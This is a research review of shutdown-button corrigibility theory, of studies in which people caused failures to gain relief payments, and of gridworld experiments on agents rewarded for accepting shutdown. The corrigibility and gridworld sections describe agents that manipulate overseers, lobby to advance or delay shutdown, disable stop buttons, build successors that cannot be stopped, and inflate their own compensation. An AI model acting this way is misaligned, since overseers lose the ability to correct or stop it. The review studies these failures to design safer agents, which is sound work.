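Holtman still counts the result as a breach of the third desideratum when the chance of winning is 50 per cent or more, because the agent may then build an arm to press its own button. In the simulation, the agent could gamble only by using the arm. If it could take the same bet without the arm, and building the arm used resources, it would not build one.

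### Counterfactual expectations

In 2015, Soares and his co-authors suggested that counterfactual reasoning might prevent the agent from managing the news, but left the details to later work. A counterfactual expectation is calculated as if something external kept the button unpressed however the coin landed, whereas a conditional expectation depends on what an unpressed button reveals about the coin.

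*Human Control* analyses one such method, causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent scores each plan twice. It uses its ordinary goal for the case where an outside intervention keeps the button unpressed, and the shutdown function for the case where an outside intervention presses it. The agent then adds the two scores and chooses the plan with the highest total, leaving its own influence over the button out of the calculation.

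This fixes the problem in the coin example. With the button held unpressed, the coin lands heads half the time whether or not there is an arm, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. If building it has any downside for the agent, the agent will watch instead. The agent also gains nothing by committing itself to do damage after bad news, since the damage would affect only the probability of a press.

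### Successors that nobody can stop

An agent may write software or build other machines that keep working after it shuts down. Soares and colleagues imagine one that runs a construction site and writes the programs for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this takes time and computing power. Theorem 6 states that the agent will prefer a successor that serves its ordinary goal slightly better, however badly that successor behaves after the button is pressed.

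Suppose software that can stop the machines lowers the value of the ordinary goal from 10 to 9.99. The shutdown function gives 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they don't.

| | Machines can stop | Machines cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal, if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown function, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correcting term | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 9.99 | 10 |

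The correcting term offsets the whole penalty of 1,000, so the agent avoids the 0.01 loss. This is moral hazard, since the agent loses nothing if shutdown fails.

Soares and his co-authors thought this would be harder to fix than managing the news, because the balancing depends on the refund. They also saw a conflict between two of the properties they wanted. An agent that pursues its ordinary goal exactly as written will devote no resources to keeping its successors correctable, but the designers want it to devote some. Telling it to preserve shutdown above everything else would be no better, since it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

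Causal indifference handles the construction site well because it counts the shutdown function separately and adds no reward to make up for correction. The score is 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 for the machines that can stop and 10 − 1,000 = −990 for those that cannot. *Human Control* confirms that agents of this kind avoid creating successors that ignore shutdown, as long as some plan allows them to obey.

### Manipulation for other reasons

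Neither form of indifference ensures that people give the right instruction. *Human Control* calls an overseer vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they should expect, given their information, to be better off with the agent shut down. The paper's proofs that the two methods are safe assume that the agent's behaviour leaves the overseer vigilant.

The paper includes a counterexample in which this assumption fails. An overseer prefers shutdown half the time and, unless the agent manipulates them, requests it in exactly those cases. Manipulation also increases the agent's ordinary reward. Under either method, the agent manipulates the overseer and then obeys any instruction it receives. The overseer sometimes fails to request a shutdown they need, and their expected utility is −0.25, compared with 0 if the agent always shut down.

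Indifference removes only the incentive to manipulate people's decision about the button. A chatbot whose training rewards long conversations might flatter its users to keep them talking, and the flattery could also make them less willing to switch it off. Compensating the chatbot for being switched off does not remove its incentive to use flattery to prolong conversations.

Ordinary utility indifference also gives the agent no incentive to maintain equipment it needs only during shutdown. If an agent has made itself indispensable, shutting it down may do so much harm that a sensible overseer leaves it on. The proof for utility indifference assumes that shutdown never leaves people worse off than an acceptable baseline.

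*Human Control* instead proposes imposing these requirements directly. The agent may maximise its reward only through plans under which the overseer stays vigilant, the agent obeys every shutdown request, and shutdown is harmless. This is sound by definition, but checking the constraints requires knowing what the overseer values, and designers who knew that completely could simply build an agent to pursue it.

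### A small gain from avoiding or pressing the button

Exact compensation sets C = V, so the gain condition Δp(C − V) > c becomes 0 > c. The agent no longer gains from correction itself, but it will still act to cause or prevent correction if the act benefits it for other reasons. A very small side benefit can therefore determine which it does.

Carey demonstrates this with a robot that has a 10 per cent chance of having a sign error in its reward function. In half of all cases, one option is worth -50 to the robot's owners, but a robot with the error values it at 54. The robot must shut down if it receives the order in a certain place, so Carey tries giving it a reward for shutting down equal to what it would expect to earn by carrying on from there. The faulty robot calculates this reward with its faulty function, so the reward matches its inflated expectations.

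If avoiding that place is very slightly worse for the robot than entering it, the robot enters and its owners can stop it. They can then expect to gain 0.9 from using the robot. If avoiding the place is very slightly better, the robot goes round it. The owners then lose 50 in one case in twenty, and no instructions they could give would make the robot worth using. Carey considers the second case just as realistic as the first, since the robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

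The designers could instead give the robot the same reward it would get by avoiding shutdown altogether. The robot would then be indifferent, and its choice would often be undefined. The designers could tell it to break ties by deferring to its owners, but it would then defer whenever one of its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and would have little of the autonomy the designers wanted.

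Holtman found the same sensitivity in the car factory. In one set of runs, the agent could press the stop button or disable it, and doing either changed that step's production slightly. When either action would lower production by 1 per cent, the agent left the button alone. When production would stay the same, it had no preference. When either action would raise production by 1 per cent, the agent pressed the button or disabled it.

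Holtman therefore requires designers to make tampering difficult. In one suggested arrangement, a remote centre regularly sends the agent signed permission to continue, and the agent treats silence as a press of the button. To disable the button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the centre's key. To press it, the agent would only have to destroy its receiver, which may be much easier. Holtman accepts this weakness because an agent that silently disables its button would usually be more dangerous than one that presses it.

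### Holtman's claim to have met the desiderata

Holtman claims that an agent with the new correcting term, and some further measures, satisfies all five desiderata from 2015. Holtman adds a sixth, that the agent must maintain the sensors and equipment it will need after a press. In the basic factory runs, the corrected agent never lobbied, even when one step of lobbying could have moved the press by five steps.

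Earlier correcting terms failed in the same factory. The 2015 formula uses what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, but Holtman's agent could predict the press with certainty. The probability of no press was then zero, so calculating the expectation meant dividing by zero. Removing the condition that nobody presses the button created a different fault. Nine petrol cars built just before the press counted as +18 under the old rewards and −18 under the new ones, so the correcting term included a bonus of 36 for cars the agent had already built. The agent valued earlier rewards more highly, so when its lobbying power was high enough, it lobbied for an earlier press to collect this bonus sooner.

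Holtman's term avoids both faults, but it still leaves the agent unwilling to give up anything to influence what happens after a press. In one run, an outside process was going to disable electric car production, and the agent could have prevented this by giving up one petrol car, but it didn't. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for letting the agent's earning capacity after a press fall below a set minimum, and the agent gave up the car.

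The penalty also made the agent choose a second petrol-car line that it could stop over one that it couldn't. As an alternative, Holtman tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of the correcting term. The agent again chose the line it could stop, but it also lobbied a little for a later press. Bearing part of the loss made the agent care about what happened after correction, which gave it a reason to delay correction.

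The penalty does not cover every successor. A machine that makes only petrol engines can keep running after a press, because the rewards then depend only on finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to avoid building such machines anyway, since an agent that is unsure of its future tasks will want machines it can redirect. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how agents will tend to behave, whereas Holtman has formal proofs for the first and fifth desiderata.

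While working on those proofs, Holtman discovered a way for the agent to inflate its own compensation. The correcting term subtracts what an agent with only the shutdown goal would earn after a press. The original agent can build a device that detects such an agent and sabotages its work. Such an agent exists only in the calculation, so the device does no real damage, but it lowers the amount subtracted, which raises the compensation. With the device in place, the factory agent lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman's improved term calculates the deduction in a way that makes such a device impossible.

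The claim about the second and third desiderata assumes that the ordinary goal gives the agent no separate reason to press or disable the button, and that tampering leaves the agent somewhat worse off. Holtman also reports that an agent that provably meets all six desiderata may still do some "lobbying for other reasons", which resembles the problem of the manipulative agent in *Human Control*.

### Thornley's three theorems

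Thornley explains why such agents are hard to design at all. Under the First Theorem, an agent with a preference about whether somebody presses the button will act on it, by trying to cause or prevent a press. Thornley assumes that the agent:

- ranks any two prospects the same way whatever other options it has, a condition called Option Set Independence
- thinks at least one step ahead
- has transitive preferences, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C
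- prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers
- does not mind shifts of probability between prospects that it ranks equally
- does not care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the results.

Thorstad, who rejects the last condition, notes that decision theorists have disputed several of the others.

The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have such a preference. It still assumes Option Set Independence and transitivity, and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, anything better than one must also be better than the other.

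Thornley's example is an agent that discovers up to five facts, in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. Each length has six possible totals, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to influence the button.

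The Third Theorem states that a patient agent will sometimes give something up for that influence. The theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and Option Set Independence, and that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it shuts down. An agent is patient if it sometimes accepts less now in return for enough later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, and doesn't mind whether shutdown comes before or after a step in which it discovers nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

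An agent that prefers shutdown will likewise make early sacrifices to bring it about. Even an agent that is indifferent between shutdown and one particular way of carrying on will give up resources to prevent shutdown if carrying on becomes slightly better, and to cause it if carrying on becomes slightly worse. A fixed compensating reward can therefore make an agent indifferent at one moment and still leave it willing to use resources to influence whether the button is pressed.

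Exact compensation avoids this result by violating Option Set Independence. The agent values shutdown as highly as four facts if continuing would bring four, but as highly as five if continuing would bring five. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise but cites the faults that Soares and his co-authors found in it. Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness instead.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

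*The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes designing a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved problem. It cites the 2015 paper, which predates Holtman's construction, but the description is still fair because Holtman's conditions on tampering and successors leave enough of the problem unsolved.

Several recent proposals avoid the need to balance a compensating reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that, for a single decision, its agent, which ranks safety above the task, will pursue the task only in ways that leave its estimate of the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. A trivial benefit like the one in Carey's game could not outweigh safety under this ranking. The paper also proves that corrigibility does not guarantee a good outcome, since an agent can respond to every human intervention and still leave people worse off.

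*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also uses a non-Archimedean ranking, in which no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a higher one. It treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Exact compensation instead requires the value of stopping to follow the value of the task at every moment.

Hudson contrasts Holtman's cancelling term with a construction that can be applied to any goal, works when the agent knows about it, and does not require the agent to have an explicit model of the world. Holtman's agent needs such a model to calculate its own compensation, which would make the method difficult to use with systems that learn directly from reward.

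## Assistance programmes in which people caused or reported the qualifying failure

Relief programmes usually start when more people are getting into trouble anyway, so it is hard to measure how many fail on purpose. If a lender offers help during a housing crash and missed payments then rise, the crash alone might explain the rise. Economists therefore look for a comparison group of similar people who went through the same downturn without being offered help.

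### Missed payments at Countrywide

From June 2008, the attorneys general of California, Illinois and more than thirty other states sued the mortgage company Countrywide for deceptive lending. Countrywide settled on 6 October and agreed to offer easier terms on the subprime mortgages it serviced (loans to people with weak credit records) once a borrower was at least sixty days behind. These loans usually had a low "teaser" interest rate for two years and a higher, variable rate for the next 28. If a borrower had paid on time until the rate went up and then fell behind, Countrywide would restore the teaser rate for five years without asking for proof of income.

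Countrywide announced the settlement about two months before it was ready to contact borrowers, so people who were up to date had time to fall sixty days behind. Web searches for "Countrywide modification" jumped in October. On one internet forum, borrowers wrote that they had skipped two payments to qualify, and some complained that the company had advised them to do so.

Mayer and colleagues measured how often borrowers who were up to date missed two payments in a row. They compared the change in this rate at Countrywide between July–September and October–December 2008 with the change at other mortgage companies, excluding Citibank, IndyMac and J.P. Morgan, which had started their own relief programmes at about the same time. Subtracting the other companies' change from Countrywide's removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as falling house prices. For example,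 if the monthly rate had risen from 5 to 6.5 per cent at Countrywide and from 5 to 6 per cent elsewhere, the crash would account for one percentage point of Countrywide's rise and the offer for the other half point.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the settlement. That assumption would be doubtful if the states had sued Countrywide because its loans were already going bad. Mayer and colleagues think the states chose Countrywide because it was the largest subprime lender and, unlike some of its rivals, was still solvent. Its borrowers also had similar credit scores, interest rates and debts to those in the comparison group.

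The ten per cent rise that Mayer and colleagues reported in 2014 amounts to 0.54 percentage points, or about one more default a month for every 185 borrowers who were up to date. The estimate in the 2011 working paper was thirteen per cent. Without adjustments for differences between loans and between borrowers, the estimate was 23 per cent.

Some of these borrowers may have been about to default anyway and simply did so a month or two early. To check, Mayer and colleagues looked separately at people who could probably have kept paying, either because they had plenty of unused credit on their cards or because their homes were worth more than they owed. The working paper gives these figures:

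| Borrowers | Monthly rate before the settlement | Extra defaults afterwards (percentage points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused card credit worth 5 or more mortgage payments | 3.0% | 0.62 | 21% |
| Unused card credit worth 2 to 4 payments | 3.9% | 0.48 | 12% |
| Unused card credit worth 0 or 1 payment | 5.5% | 0.66 | 12% |
| Owed less than the home was worth | 3.1% | 0.47 | 15% |
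| Owed 100 to 120% of its worth | 3.9% | 0.66 | 17% |
| Owed more than 120% of its worth | 7.8% | 0.83 | 11% |

The relative increase in defaults was largest among people with a lot of unused credit. They were the least likely to default otherwise, so a similar number of extra defaults made a larger proportional difference. Their extra defaults are good evidence of deliberate default, because a borrower with five months of spare credit had to choose to stop paying, whereas one who was already running out of money would have qualified for relief without doing anything. In percentage points, the increase was about the same for comfortable and struggling borrowers, so it is not evidence that the comfortable ones were keener to exploit the offer.

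Countrywide's borrowers became no more likely than the comparison group to fall behind on credit cards, which the settlement did not cover. But the chance that they would default on their main mortgage while staying up to date on a second one rose by 57 per cent. Among Countrywide's borrowers with fixed-rate loans, defaults rose by about 30 per cent on subprime loans, which were eligible for relief, but did not rise on the others. If Countrywide's customers had simply been in worse financial trouble than other people, defaults should have risen on both kinds of loan.

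One weakness of the estimate is that defaults at Countrywide had already begun to rise relative to the comparison group in the quarter before the settlement, by about half as much as they rose afterwards. Borrowers with the most unused credit showed no earlier rise, so the result for them is more reliable than the overall figure. The effect was also short-lived. In January and February 2009, the extra defaults were no longer statistically significant after the full set of adjustments, perhaps because most of the people willing to skip payments had already done so. Mayer and colleagues did not measure how many people the programme saved from losing their homes, so they do not claim that it did more harm than good.

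Li and Zhao (2016), in *Strategic Default Induced by Loan Modification Programs*, studied the same settlement and found a larger effect. They estimate that by January 2009 it had added about nine percentage points to a default rate of 30 per cent. They also found deliberate default among people who were already behind, and more of it among riskier loans. The disagreement is probably due in part to measurement, since Li and Zhao appear to count everyone in default by a certain date, whereas Mayer and colleagues count new defaults each month among people who had been paying. The finding about riskier loans is also less at odds with the table above than it seems, because the largest increase in percentage points there is among the people who owed most relative to the value of their homes.

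### Families entering New York's shelters

A family that enters a homeless shelter gives up far more than a homeowner who damages a credit record by skipping two payments, but in New York City in the 1980s and early 1990s the family could also gain more. According to City Journal's *Hard Lessons on Homelessness*, families became eligible for permanent housing after twelve months in the shelter system, and the city later cut the wait to nine months.

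In March 1988, under Mayor Ed Koch, New York City was moving 245 families a month from shelters into subsidised housing. David Dinkins, who became mayor in 1990, had criticised Koch for moving them too slowly, and by March 1990 the city was moving 521 a month. The number of families in shelters then rose from just over 3,000 that spring to about 5,700 in the summer of 1993. Most people accepted the explanation that the offer of a subsidised flat had drawn many new families into the shelters. Dinkins came to accept it too, and the city slowed its placements.

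Cragg and O'Flaherty (1994), in *Measuring the Incentive to be Homeless*, tested this explanation, which they called the "Dinkins deluge hypothesis". In their accounting, the number of families in shelters at the end of a month is the number at the start, plus new arrivals, minus those the city has housed and those who have left on their own. Housing one more family lowers the total by one, so a placement would raise the total only if it attracted more than one new family.

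To estimate how many it attracted, they divided the number of families in shelters by the previous month's placements, which gives a rough waiting time for a flat. They then used monthly records from March 1986 to December 1992 to check whether more families arrived when the wait was shorter, allowing for rents, unemployment and other conditions. They had no second city to compare, so they compared New York with itself at different times. This is weaker evidence than the Countrywide comparison because much else changed in New York over those years.

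They found that a wait one month shorter brought in about three more families a month, against an average of 828. In average conditions, 100 extra placements attracted 19 to 45 new families, depending on the estimate used, so the shelters would have held 55 to 81 fewer families than without the placements. In the conditions of April 1990, when the flood was supposed to have started, 100 extra placements would have attracted only one to four families.

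The effect was so small that spring because the wait was already short. With 3,100 families in shelters and 521 placements a month, the wait is about six months, and ten more placements a month shorten it by about three days. At 100 placements a month, the same ten would shorten it by nearly three months. Adding one place to a programme that helps very few people can therefore attract more newcomers than adding one to a programme that helps many.

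Cragg and O'Flaherty also simulated other policies. They estimated that if the city had kept placing 521 families a month, it would have had about 3,000 families in shelters at the end of 1993 instead of about 5,500. If it had gone back to placing 245 a month in early 1990, it would have had more than 8,000. On these estimates, the city made its shelters more crowded by acting on its fear of the incentive.

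Cragg and O'Flaherty reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study, *Do Homeless Shelter Conditions Determine Shelter Population?* (1999). They found that better prospects of a flat did bring more families into the shelters, but far too few to offset the number who left for subsidised housing. They attribute much of the growth in the shelter population to the slower placements, and the rest to the recession of 1990 to 1992, the falling value of welfare benefits, more applications for public housing and more comfortable shelters.

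Two other findings in the 1994 paper count against a strong incentive. Families already in the shelters were no less likely to leave on their own when the wait was short, although they knew more about the queue than anyone outside. In October 1990 the city also began offering some subsidised flats to families who had not entered a shelter, hoping they would stay out, but the offer had no measurable effect on arrivals. If many families had been entering shelters only to get a flat, the chance to get one without entering should have kept some of them away.

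But the estimates are imprecise. When Cragg and O'Flaherty used only the data from 1988 onwards, the effect of the wait was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. In the version most favourable to the popular explanation, they could not rule out that, in average conditions, new arrivals cancelled out every placement. They also had to fill in several months of missing placement figures. They warn against applying the result elsewhere, since no other American city had such a large family shelter system or linked it so closely to subsidised housing.

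The comfort of the shelters may have attracted more families than the flats did. After 1988, more families arrived when the city relied less on hotels and more on a newer type of shelter with private rooms and counselling. City Journal, however, reports that most homeless families preferred the hotels because they had more freedom there. Better shelters make homelessness easier to bear. Unlike extra placements, they attract families without moving any out, so an equally small rise in arrivals would make the shelters more crowded.

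Even if no family entered a shelter to get a flat, giving shelter families priority for scarce subsidised housing delayed other poor families that had stayed out of the shelters. Cragg and O'Flaherty regard this as the most serious objection to the policy.

### Disability labels in Texas schools

In the 1990s, Texas paid school districts extra for each pupil they served as disabled. The districts decided which pupils to classify that way, so they could get the money by reporting a failure, without having to cause one.

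The state's funding rules gave some districts more extra aid per disabled pupil than others. Cullen (2003), in *The impact of fiscal incentives on student disability rates*, compared these districts to measure how aid affected the classification of pupils as disabled between the school years 1991–92 and 1996–97. Cullen's central estimates imply that financial incentives can explain nearly 40 per cent of the growth in disability rates.

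That is a share of the growth, not of all pupils labelled disabled. If the proportion of pupils classified as disabled had risen from 10 to 12 per cent, for instance, the incentives would account for a little under 0.8 points of the two-point rise.

Two different responses to state aid could produce the 40 per cent figure. A district might classify a slow reader as disabled purely to collect the aid, and give the child no extra help. Or it might have ignored a child with dyslexia for years because special teaching was expensive, and test the child once the state agreed to pay. States provide the extra money to encourage the second response. Taken at face value, Cullen's estimate therefore sets an upper limit on the share of the growth that was relabelling for money, which could be anywhere from nothing to nearly 40 per cent.

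If the growth was concentrated in mild disabilities, schools could have been inventing them or finding ones they had previously overlooked. A mild learning disability is easy both to invent and to overlook, whereas schools seldom do either with blindness. Telling these explanations apart would require independent assessments of the newly classified children, or evidence on whether they received more teaching and benefited from it. The distinction matters for policy because funding schools by total enrolment removes both the reward for inventing a disability and the money for discovering one.

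### Children coached to seem disabled

In the same years, a child's disability could also bring money directly to the family. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal programme for poor people who are elderly or disabled, paid up to $458 a month for a disabled child in the mid-1990s, with no limit on the number of children per household. The number of children on the programme roughly tripled in about five years, from 300,000 to almost 900,000. News reports alleged that parents were telling their children to misbehave, fail tests and fake symptoms in front of doctors.

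The rapid growth had other causes, though it made the stories plausible. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled in Sullivan v. Zebley that the Social Security Administration (SSA) had been holding children to a stricter standard than adults. From 1991, children who did not meet the medical criteria could still qualify if an individual assessment showed that they could not function as other children their age did. *Social Security* (1995), by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that approvals rose from 38 to 56 per cent of applications in the first two years. More than 200,000 children qualified through the new assessment.

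The new assessment explains only part of the growth. GAO's *Social Security* (1994) found that most of the newly approved children would have qualified without it. The SSA also revised its medical criteria for mental impairments in December 1990, adding conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* also attributes part of the growth to changes in law, regulation and court rulings.

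Still, the new rules may have made coaching easier, because examiners relied more on what parents and teachers said about a child's behaviour. The GAO criticised the new assessment for depending so heavily on their judgement. But when the SSA reviewed the evidence in 1994, it found little sign of widespread coaching (Schnaiberg, 1994, *Report Finds Little Fraud in Income Program for Disabled*).

From June 1994 the SSA also looked for new cases by asking the state agencies that decide on disability to flag any child they suspected of being coached. They usually suspected coaching because the child had behaved oddly in a psychological test. GAO's *SSA Initiatives to Identify Coaching* (1996) reports that by July 1995 the agencies had flagged 1,232 of about 460,000 children's cases, or roughly one in 370. Only 77 of the flagged children are known to have been awarded benefits.

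A telephone hotline for teachers and other school staff produced allegations about 232 children. Some of the allegations concerned other matters, such as parents misspending the money. Of the 232 children, 119 were receiving benefits, and the SSA recommended another look at 83. By July 1995, 19 of the 83 had lost their benefits, five had kept them, and the outcome for the other 59 was unknown.

These figures can't show how common coaching was. A well-coached child looks like a disabled child, so an examiner has no reason to flag the case. The GAO therefore warned in 1995 that studies of case files could not rule out coaching, and that measuring its extent was "virtually impossible". Nearly all the suspected cases came from the SSA's Atlanta, Chicago and Dallas regions. Parents there may have coached their children more, or examiners there may only have been more suspicious.

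The inquiries make it unlikely that coaching drove the programme's growth. Suppose that for every coached child whom examiners flagged and who still received benefits, nine others got through unnoticed. That would make 770 coached children out of 460,000 cases, less than 0.2 per cent. To explain hundreds of thousands of new awards, coaching would have had to be far more common and far more skilful than anything the agencies or teachers reported.

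### Chemical plants that made more waste gas

Carbon credits are a payment for reducing pollution rather than aid to people in need, but they can create the same incentive. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, companies could earn credits by cutting greenhouse gas emissions and sell those credits to buyers who needed to offset their own emissions. Companies could earn some of these credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. A plant that produced no HFC-23 could not earn credits for destroying it.

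Plants were paid far more for destroying HFC-23 than it cost them. HFC-23 warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over twenty years, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, so destroying a tonne earned thousands of credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that plants could destroy the gas for less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. If a tonne earns 12,000 credits and each sells for €10, the plant receives €120,000 and spends less than €12,000.

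Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* that all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or another potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits by producing more of it. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, the three large projects all removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and increased production of the gases that year.

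A plant that sells more refrigerant will produce more waste gas, so a rise in waste gas is not suspicious in itself. But Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that at two or more of the plants, output of the main product did not rise to match. It adds that credit income could exceed even the cost of making the main product. A plant could then profit by running its production line for the waste alone.

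Schneider and Kollmuss compared each plant with its own past, using a small sample of three projects. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Kollmuss acknowledging that they could not prove fraud, and reports that Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre disputed their account. But the timing is hard to explain otherwise, since all three increased production at the same time, just when doing so became profitable.

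Similar evidence comes from developing countries, where plants earned credits through a separate scheme called the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Schneider's earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants making HCFC-22 produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. This is more convincing than a single jump, because an unrelated change at a plant is unlikely to coincide with crediting periods more than once.

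A study by the research institute Resources for the Future is more favourable to the CDM. Carbon Pulse reports that some plants had increased production between 2001 and 2004, the years the scheme used to set their baselines, and later received too many credits. Others received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. But this hardly shows that plants ignored the incentive. Some may have increased production to raise their baselines, which would be another way of influencing the payment.

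The extra gas could harm the climate even if the plants destroyed all of it. Each credit allows its buyer to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide, so a credit for destroying gas that would not otherwise have been made adds to total emissions. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, reviewed the whole scheme to which the Russian projects belonged. They concluded that about three-quarters of its credits probably did not represent additional reductions, and that it may have let global emissions rise by about 600 million tonnes. Most of the project types they reviewed did not involve waste gas, so plants that produced extra gas in order to destroy it can account for only part of that total.

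### Payment, cost and control

The gain condition depends on the size of the benefit, what people lose by failing and how much control they have over the trigger. The evidence is best for the size of the benefit, because several studies compare similar people or firms that stood to gain different amounts. Only the Countrywide customers whose loans were eligible for relief defaulted more. Texas districts classified more pupils when each classified pupil brought in more aid, and chemical plants produced less HFC-23 when they could not sell credits for it.

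How people responded to a programme seems to have depended on what they had to go through to qualify, as well as on the benefit. A subsidised flat in New York was probably worth at least as much to a poor family as a lower interest rate was to a homeowner, but families had to live in a shelter for months first, and few entered one to get a flat. Countrywide's borrowers risked their credit records, but they were less likely to lose their homes while they waited because the company had agreed to suspend foreclosure for anyone who might be eligible. A chemical plant had to pay only for making and burning some extra gas.

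The programmes differed just as much in how much control people had over the qualifying failure. Any borrower could stop paying, a school district wrote its own classifications, and a plant manager could decide how to run the plant. Parents who coached a child had to deceive a psychologist and hope that the child's teachers would not contradict them. Among the flagged children whose outcomes are known, fewer than 7 per cent received benefits, whereas more than half of all applicants had succeeded in the first years of the new assessment. Coaching that an examiner noticed did not make approval likely, though many of the flagged children may have had weak claims to begin with.

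These comparisons between programmes are only suggestive. The studies measure different things, so a ten per cent rise in monthly defaults can't be ranked against a 40 per cent share of the growth in disability labels. The three factors also tend to occur together. The chemical plants had a large payment, a low cost and almost complete control, and nobody can tell from their records which mattered most.

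The plants were also businesses, unlike the households. A homeowner may avoid defaulting out of shame, or because they never calculated whether it would save them money, but a company that sells thousands of credits has staff whose job is to calculate what is profitable.

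## AI systems trained with rewards for being corrected

An AI system can learn a behaviour in training that increases its reward without calculating that it does so. There is little direct evidence on whether training leads systems to fail in order to be corrected. The evidence comes from small simulated grids and from language models trained to correct their own answers. Some of the researchers came across the problem only while trying to build something else.

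### A reward of 128 for shutting down

Hudson published two gridworld experiments in October 2025 and revised them in August 2026. A gridworld is a simulated map of tiles on which an agent moves one step at a time. In the first experiment, the agent has to cross two tiles on its way to a goal, and each tile has a 90 per cent chance of triggering a shutdown. One tile represents the operators' official channel, whose requests the agent can refuse, and the other represents an unofficial shutdown that it cannot refuse. Each tile has a button that disables it. Hudson wanted the agents to disable the unofficial tile, leave the official one working, and shut down on request.

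Agents earned 32 for reaching the goal, discounted by 5 per cent per step, and lost 0.5 for bumping into a wall. Hudson trained agents in five ways. Standard agents got nothing for shutting down. Two other groups got a reward only when a correction happened, 2 for one group and 128 for the other. A fourth group had no way to refuse an official request. The fifth group used Hudson's own method, which adds a reward of 8 whenever the agent chooses to accept shutdown, whether or not a request comes.

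Hudson repeated the training 64 times for each group, with different random starting values, and then tested the agents on the grid. The table gives the percentage that accepted an official shutdown.

| Training | Both tiles working | Unofficial tile already disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 9.4 | 9.4 |
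| Unable to refuse | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Hudson's method | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Hudson's method did about as well as possible, since the official tile produces a request only 90 per cent of the time. The reward of 128 had almost no effect. Six of the 64 agents accepted shutdown when both tiles were working, compared with four of the standard agents, and chance could easily produce that difference.

An agent that receives a request on the official tile gets 128 for accepting it and less than 32 for refusing and walking on, so the payoff gap is more than +96. An agent that receives no request does best to step off the tile and back on until it gets one, as in Hudson's illustration of the looping agent. Each return visit has an expected value of over 100. Hudson reports that no agent learned to do this. Agents that received no request went on to the goal, and most that received one refused it.

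The likely reason is how training began. Before the main training of 1,024 episodes, every agent practised good routes to the goal for 512 episodes, taking only actions that refuse shutdown. Afterwards, it could still accept shutdown but was more likely to refuse. An agent that usually refuses seldom collects the reward of 128, so the main training has few chances to reinforce acceptance. Hudson's method rewards the choice to accept even on steps when no request comes, so the agent collects the reward for accepting far more often.

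This result is weak evidence that large rewards for an event such as shutdown are safe. The agents never learned that shutdown brought a high reward, so they could hardly have learned to seek it.

The agents that could not refuse behaved as the theory predicts for a negative payoff gap. They disabled the official tile in 63 per cent of runs when both tiles were working, and in 80 per cent when the unofficial one was already off. They also reached the goal less reliably. When the official tile was off from the start and they therefore had nothing to avoid, over a third still failed to reach it.

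### Fruit that brings an update

In the second experiment, the agent collects fruit around trees and earns a reward of 1 for each piece, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised. If the agent picks a supervised fruit, it has a 90 per cent chance of receiving an update. If it accepts the update, a different policy, which picks only ripe fruit, takes over. Picking supervised fruit is a simple example of a qualifying failure, because it is the behaviour that the overseers want to correct.

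The five groups were the same as before, except that the event payments were 1 and 64 and Hudson's method added 2 for accepting. An agent that picked a fruit at every step forever would collect a discounted total of 20, so a payment of 64 again makes the payoff gap strongly positive. This time the practice stage treated accepting and refusing alike. The main training was much longer, at about 16,000 episodes. Hudson trained each group 32 times and tested each agent on 1,024 random maps. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the agent accepted an update, when fruit covered 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the tiles near the trees. An agent that avoids supervised fruit has no update to accept, so it can score low without refusing any.

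| Training | 60% fruit | 40% fruit | 20% fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Reward of 1 for an update | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Reward of 64 for an update | 96.4 | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Unable to refuse | 30.0 | 47.9 | 64.5 |
| Hudson's method | 97.7 | 98.2 | 95.0 |

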